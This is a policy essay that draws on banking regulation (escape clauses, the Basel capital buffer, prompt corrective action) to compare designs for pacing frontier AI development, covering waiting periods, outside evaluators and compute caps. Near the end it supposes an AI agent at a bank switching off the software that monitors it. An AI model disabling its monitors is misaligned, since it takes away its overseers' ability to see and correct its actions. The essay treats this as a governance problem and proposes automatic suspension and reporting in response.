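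If the penalty for breaking the promise is too low, the clause can do more harm than a rigid rule, because the result then depends on what the public expects. Suppose the penalty is 4. A bank that the public trusts gains only 2.67 by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise. But if the public expects 2% inflation, keeping the promise would cause a recession. The bank then gains 6 by breaking it, so it accepts the penalty and delivers the expected 2%.

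An AI race could work the same way. Suppose a developer may lower its safeguards once a rival with no safeguards comes close to a dangerous capability. A rival that expects the developer to use this clause has less reason to hold back, and if it speeds up, the developer is then justified in using the clause. Anthropic's old escape clause required little in return beyond pressing the government to regulate. A stricter clause could require a vote by outside directors, or bar the company from training a larger model for a fixed period after using it.

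The political penalty for overriding a commitment also depends on whether anyone objects. In a later article, Lohmann argued that the penalty for overriding an institution is neither zero nor infinite, because some departures damage its credibility and others draw little objection. Vague commitments reduce the penalty, since outsiders can't tell when a company has departed from one.

### A formula that advises: the Basel buffer

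Under guided discretion, a published indicator sets the default response, and decision-makers may depart from it if they explain why. Bank regulators adopted this approach for the countercyclical capital buffer after the 2008 financial crisis. The buffer requires banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money during a boom, and regulators lower the requirement in a bust so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

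The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells national regulators how to run it. The indicator is the credit gap, G, which is lending as a percentage of GDP minus its long-term trend. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula:

- If G is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is 0%.
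- If G is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 0.3125 × G − 0.625.
- If G is above 10, the buffer is 2.5%, and the regulator may set it higher.

If lending is 126% of GDP and the trend is 120%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the formula gives 1.25%. A bank with 100 billion euros of assets, weighted by how risky they are, would then need another 1.25 billion of capital.

Applied mechanically, the formula can move the requirement in the wrong direction. Suppose lending equals GDP, and GDP then falls by 5% while lending stays the same. The ratio of lending to GDP rises from 100% to about 105%, so the formula could raise the requirement by up to 1.6 percentage points during a recession. The German version partly addresses this by keeping the previous quarter's figure whenever GDP is lower than a year earlier, but somebody still has to decide to release the buffer.

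Economists disagree about how well the credit-to-GDP gap works as an indicator. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends it as a robust single sign of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises, but grants that many of the criticisms have merit. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, used data from EU countries and found that the gap is not always the best indicator to use for covering banks' loan losses.

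Britain's experience shows what discretion can add. Its credit gap was well below zero in 2017, because lending had shrunk relative to the economy since the crisis, so the formula gave 0%. But the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decided that November to raise the buffer to 1%, and in March 2020 it cut the buffer to zero to help banks lend through the pandemic. If it had followed the formula, it would have had nothing to release. The US Federal Reserve kept its buffer at zero throughout these years, so it had none to release. Regulators can easily leave a buffer at zero when that is the default, and an advisory formula does not oblige them to raise it.

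The current Basel text from the Bank for International Settlements also allows a buffer for a single kind of lending, such as home loans. An AI version could likewise use a separate default for biology or hacking, where a general capability index might miss a sudden jump.

### A minimum with freedom to do more: prompt corrective action

The US Congress gave its regulators less room when it dealt with weak banks. In the 1980s, regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks they supervised. *Bank Supervision*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, looked at 72 cases and judged that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37. A 1991 law then introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. In simplified form, the steps are:

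| Capital as a share of assets | What regulators must at least do |
|---|---|
| 4% or more | Nothing drastic |
| Below 4% | Demand a plan to restore capital and limit the bank's growth |
| Below 3% | Also force it to raise capital, find a buyer or change its management |
| 2% or less | Close it or take it over, normally within 90 days |

Regulators may always act earlier or go further than a fixed trigger requires, so their discretion mostly allows more caution. This resembles the inflation cap that Athey and colleagues derived, which limits discretion in only one direction.

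The capital trigger fired too late, because trouble usually showed up in a bank's loans, earnings or management before it reached its capital. The GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reported that more than 300 banks failed in the crisis that began in 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. According to American Banker's *GAO: Regulators' Response System Needs to be Fixed*, the agency found that failed banks that had gone through the procedure did little better at limiting the fund's losses than those that had not.

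Capital lags because it falls only when a bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $6 million of capital, and is about to lose $5 million on loan defaults. Its capital ratio stays at 6% until it writes down the loans, then drops to about 1%. Regulators then have 90 days to close the bank.

A review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and attributed the problems to the rule's reliance on capital and to the speed of the downturn. *Fixing prompt corrective action* notes that failed banks had a higher average loss rate than before the rule existed, though the severity of the crisis probably explains some of that. The paper proposes replacing the capital ratio with a measure based on loans that borrowers have stopped repaying.

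In 2011 the GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers not based on capital. They did consider it but added none, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed while their reported capital was still above the thresholds. Regulators were free to do more than the triggers required, but that did not help either. They knew about problems at Signature but did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed. At Silicon Valley Bank, the GAO found that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards for risk management may have contributed to the delay in acting.

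A developer's declaration that a model has crossed a capability threshold is like a bank's reported capital, because the developer largely chooses when to admit it. A minimum response tied to that declaration could come late, as when regulators close a bank only after it has become insolvent. A law could instead tie the response to something the developer controls less, such as the date training ended.

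### Making the developer rebut a presumption

A rule can also presume danger and require the developer to argue otherwise. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this internally, with two executives judging the argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a version in which, before deploying a model, a company must convince third-party auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

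This fixes the default and the burden of proof, but the auditors still have to decide how good an argument must be. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks they can't yet do this because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects auditors, under heavy pressure to let work continue, to rely on unprincipled judgments and end up approving dangerous models. They might also favour some companies over others. The method also does nothing to address the theft of a company's algorithms before it has deployed anything dangerous.

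His main objection is strong for the risk of losing control of a model, but weaker for biological risks, where a company can at least show that months of expert attacks failed to get past its filters. A presumption works best if a developer with a safe model can rebut it in practice. Otherwise it becomes a ban, or a formality if auditors accept inadequate evidence.

A numerical standard would still require judgment. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the government might eventually require each company to stay below a maximum level of risk, as measured by independent assessors. Their example is a 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year for a company always at the limit. They consider this the best design if governments carry it out well, but less robust than simpler limits if the government is incompetent or malicious, because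 risk assessment is so subjective.

### Reviewing the threshold itself

Any number in these rules will go out of date. Over time, a compute threshold can cover models that have proved harmless, miss smaller ones that have become dangerous, or both. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that California's SB 1047, an earlier AI bill, provided no way to update its definitions except for an inflation adjustment.

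They expect three objections to giving an agency this power: companies want to be able to plan, legislators fear that the agency will extend the law too far, and the agency may lack expertise. They propose reviews on a fixed timetable, a competent body with enough staff, and a purpose clause that limits what any update may do. The clause might restrict updates to the most advanced models in at least one field, so that an agency could not use a law on catastrophic risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. SB 53 does part of this by requiring California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

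Each regular review also gives a threshold's opponents a chance to weaken it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold when its models were about to reach it. A law could guard against this by applying any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the review. It could also set a default for when the reviewer does nothing. For instance, the compute threshold could halve every year unless the agency publishes reasons for a different number.

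### What the AI proposals fix

Most of the mixed proposals for AI from late 2026 combine these designs. They leave different questions to different people.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What someone must judge | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal wait | At least 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Which models and which work it covers; whether to lengthen it | A qualified agency |
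| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | Whether a model advances the frontier; which research it covers | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's | Whether safety practices are adequate and work as described | The evaluators |
| Power to block training or release | A defined procedure | Whether the risk is unacceptable | The government |
| Compute reallocation | A maximum share for capability research | Which work counts as capability research | The company, checked by an auditor |

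### Waiting periods

According to text quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei would let an agency substantially lengthen the legally required wait he proposes. Like prompt corrective action, the wait sets a minimum and allows discretion only toward more caution. It also does not require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous, a question that has troubled Anthropic's biology testers.

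Anthropic's own version is shorter and easier to abandon. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that the company may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends to investor pressure. A more charitable explanation is that waiting puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too.

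Neither version would slow AI down by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. At the pace METR estimated in October, time horizons grow about 1.4-fold in 60 days. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two.

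Lifland expects the 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run to delay that automation by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" in such a close race. They could both be right, since a delay can set a company back against its competitors without doing much to slow dangerous capabilities. The postponement also freed staff for security work, and Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

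All these delay estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and are very uncertain, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also assumes the law would cover every small improvement. A law limited to models with "significantly greater" capabilities would let a company make ten modest upgrades without waiting.

The critics want something much longer. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap, and Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

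A short wait could still be worthwhile if somebody tests the model during it. Fourteen days is about enough for one of METR's time-horizon tests. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

### Evaluators and the power to block

That study shows what an outsider with access can add. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that it had exceeded two overall. The public learned of this difference because METR had read both versions.

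Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

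Parekh writes that Amodei modelled the evaluators on bank supervisors. The bank failures of 2023 are a warning, because the supervisors had access, knew of problems and still acted late. An evaluator's finding is more likely to matter if it has a fixed consequence. For example, after an adverse finding, a law could automatically extend the waiting period until the company has answered in writing and an agency has accepted the answer.

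Amodei would also let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but sees no way to avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still prefers the government's judgment to that of companies assessing their own models.

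A law can still set deadlines and require review when officials use their judgment. In an emergency, the government could block a model immediately, but the block would lapse unless officials gave written reasons within a week and an independent panel confirmed it within a month. The June order against Claude Fable 5 could have come just as quickly under such a law, and Anthropic would have had a standard and a deadline to hold the government to.

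Companies may also do no more than the legal minimum. Amodei's answer is that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued, a view Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A developer that met the minimum but ignored an obvious danger could then still owe damages.

### Limits on compute for research

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. That is far longer than the delays expected from the waiting periods. The weak point is still how a company classifies its projects. Dean and Larsen would split that work between AI and human reviewers.

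Lifland and colleagues would avoid some of that judgment by requiring a company to spend at least, for example, 70% of its computing on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, with few exceptions. Auditors would check that the company had published the work instead of deciding whether it counted as safety. A company would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because its rivals could copy what it published. The government would adjust the percentages as it measured how fast AI was improving, which makes this a form of guided discretion.

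Where the extra computing for safety should come from is disputed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits how much service customers may lose. In the model, taking computing from customers early reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions. These results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cut capability research. Among rules that kept a constant share for safety, choosing the share before knowing how well safety research would work did almost as well as choosing it afterwards, unless that research also made AI more capable. This gives some support to fixing the share in advance, though the result depends on the numbers Gan chose for the model.

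Waiting periods need computing records too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on its computers if nobody monitors them. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

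### Overhang and how to lift a limit

A limit may stop companies from using progress without stopping the progress itself. The unused progress is called overhang, and Larsen and colleagues explain that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some. Under a limit on pretraining loss, companies keep finding better algorithms that they can't yet use. Under a compute cap, they hold chips that they could switch back to research, and under a waiting period, they have stronger models on their servers. If the limit ends or one company breaks it, capabilities can jump. Thieves could also steal the unused algorithms and use them without being bound by the limit.

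Suppose AI abilities normally grow tenfold a year, and a limit freezes the models in use for six months while research continues at 60% of its usual speed. By the end, companies can build models twice as capable as those in use, a gap known as overhang. If the government lifts the limit in one day, the public gets that doubling all at once. The limit has still gained time, because abilities would have grown 3.2-fold without it. Larsen and colleagues likewise argue that overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier.

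The government could instead raise the limit month by month. Once research is back at full speed, it adds about 21% a month to what models could do. If the limit also rises by 21% a month, the overhang never shrinks, and models in use stay half as capable as they could be. If it rises by 36% a month, the overhang is gone after six months. These figures are invented, and real progress comes in jumps, but a gradual release can only end if the limit rises faster than capabilities do.

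A compute cap is simpler to lift gradually because the government controls the number directly. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, capability research takes 64% of a company's computing before any cap. Going from 15% back to 64% at once would more than quadruple the computing available for research. Raising the cap by about a third each quarter, to 20%, 27%, 36%, 48% and then 64%, would spread this increase over 15 months. Equal steps of ten percentage points would be worse, because the first would increase research computing by two thirds and the last by much less.

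Each increase in the cap could depend on a safety condition, such as outside testers failing to steal a model's weights. The law would fix the condition and the size of each increase, and an agency would judge whether the company had met the condition. Increases should also be reversible. If one led to serious incidents, the cap could return automatically to its previous level while the agency investigated. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, and prefers pacing because it allows the speed to go up as well as down.

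### Five signals, three kinds of response

The choice between these designs depends on the evidence a decider is likely to face. The table rates five possible signals. Reversibility is how easily the decider could undo the response after a false alarm.

| Signal | Indicator quality | Lag | Ease of gaming | Pressure on the decider | Reversibility | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run above a compute threshold | Precise, but a poor guide to danger | None | Moderate | Low | High | Trigger |
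| Biology test close to the threshold | Good at showing safety, poor at showing danger | Days to a year | Moderate | High before a launch | High for filters, low for a long halt | Presumption |
| AI research speeding up | Poor | Months | High | Very high | Moderate | Judgment above a fixed minimum |
| Misaligned behaviour in use | Clear event, unclear cause | Minutes to months | High, by not looking | High | High for one system | Judgment after an automatic suspension |
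| Theft of model weights | Good once confirmed | Hours to months | Low, but easy to conceal | High | High | Trigger |

Crossing a compute threshold should automatically trigger notification, tests and access for evaluators. These measures are a small burden if the alarm is false. Crossing the threshold should not by itself stop a training run, because compute is a poor guide to danger.

Because the quick biology tests can no longer show whether the model is below the threshold, the developer should have to keep strong filters in place unless it persuades an outside assessor that the model is well below it. The burden of filters is small compared with the harm they might prevent, so it makes sense to require them even if the probability of that harm is fairly low. The developer should have to meet the same standard before publishing the model's weights, because nobody could take them back.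 A year-long halt to all development would need much stronger evidence.

**Faster AI research.** This is the hardest of the five. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Whether a twofold trigger had been met would therefore depend largely on the choice of method. But leaving everything to the company would give the decision to the people under the most pressure, which is when a rule is most useful. A fixed wait for every stronger model avoids the measurement problem. An outside agency could lengthen the wait when several indicators pointed the same way, but the company should not be able to shorten it.

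**Misaligned behaviour.** Suppose an AI agent at a bank switches off the software that monitors it. The company can see what happened but can't immediately tell whether the cause was a bug, a badly worded instruction or a tendency the model would show elsewhere. Its system should suspend that agent automatically, since restarting it is easy. The company should also have to tell its evaluators within a fixed number of days. Deciding whether to withdraw the whole model then requires judgment about the cause, preferably with the evaluators involved. A rule that withdrew a model after a set number of incidents would give companies an incentive to monitor less, because undetected incidents wouldn't count.

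**Stolen weights.** A company that confirms its model weights were stolen has strong commercial reasons to keep quiet, and its delay could leave other people too little time to prepare. The law should require it to tell the government within a day or so, cut off unnecessary access to its remaining models and preserve the evidence. The company can do all of this without knowing who the thief is or how dangerous the model would be in their hands. It should also have to report a suspected theft, because an unnecessary confidential report does very little harm. The government's next steps, such as warning hospitals or trying to disrupt the thief's servers, depend on details that no threshold could specify in advance.
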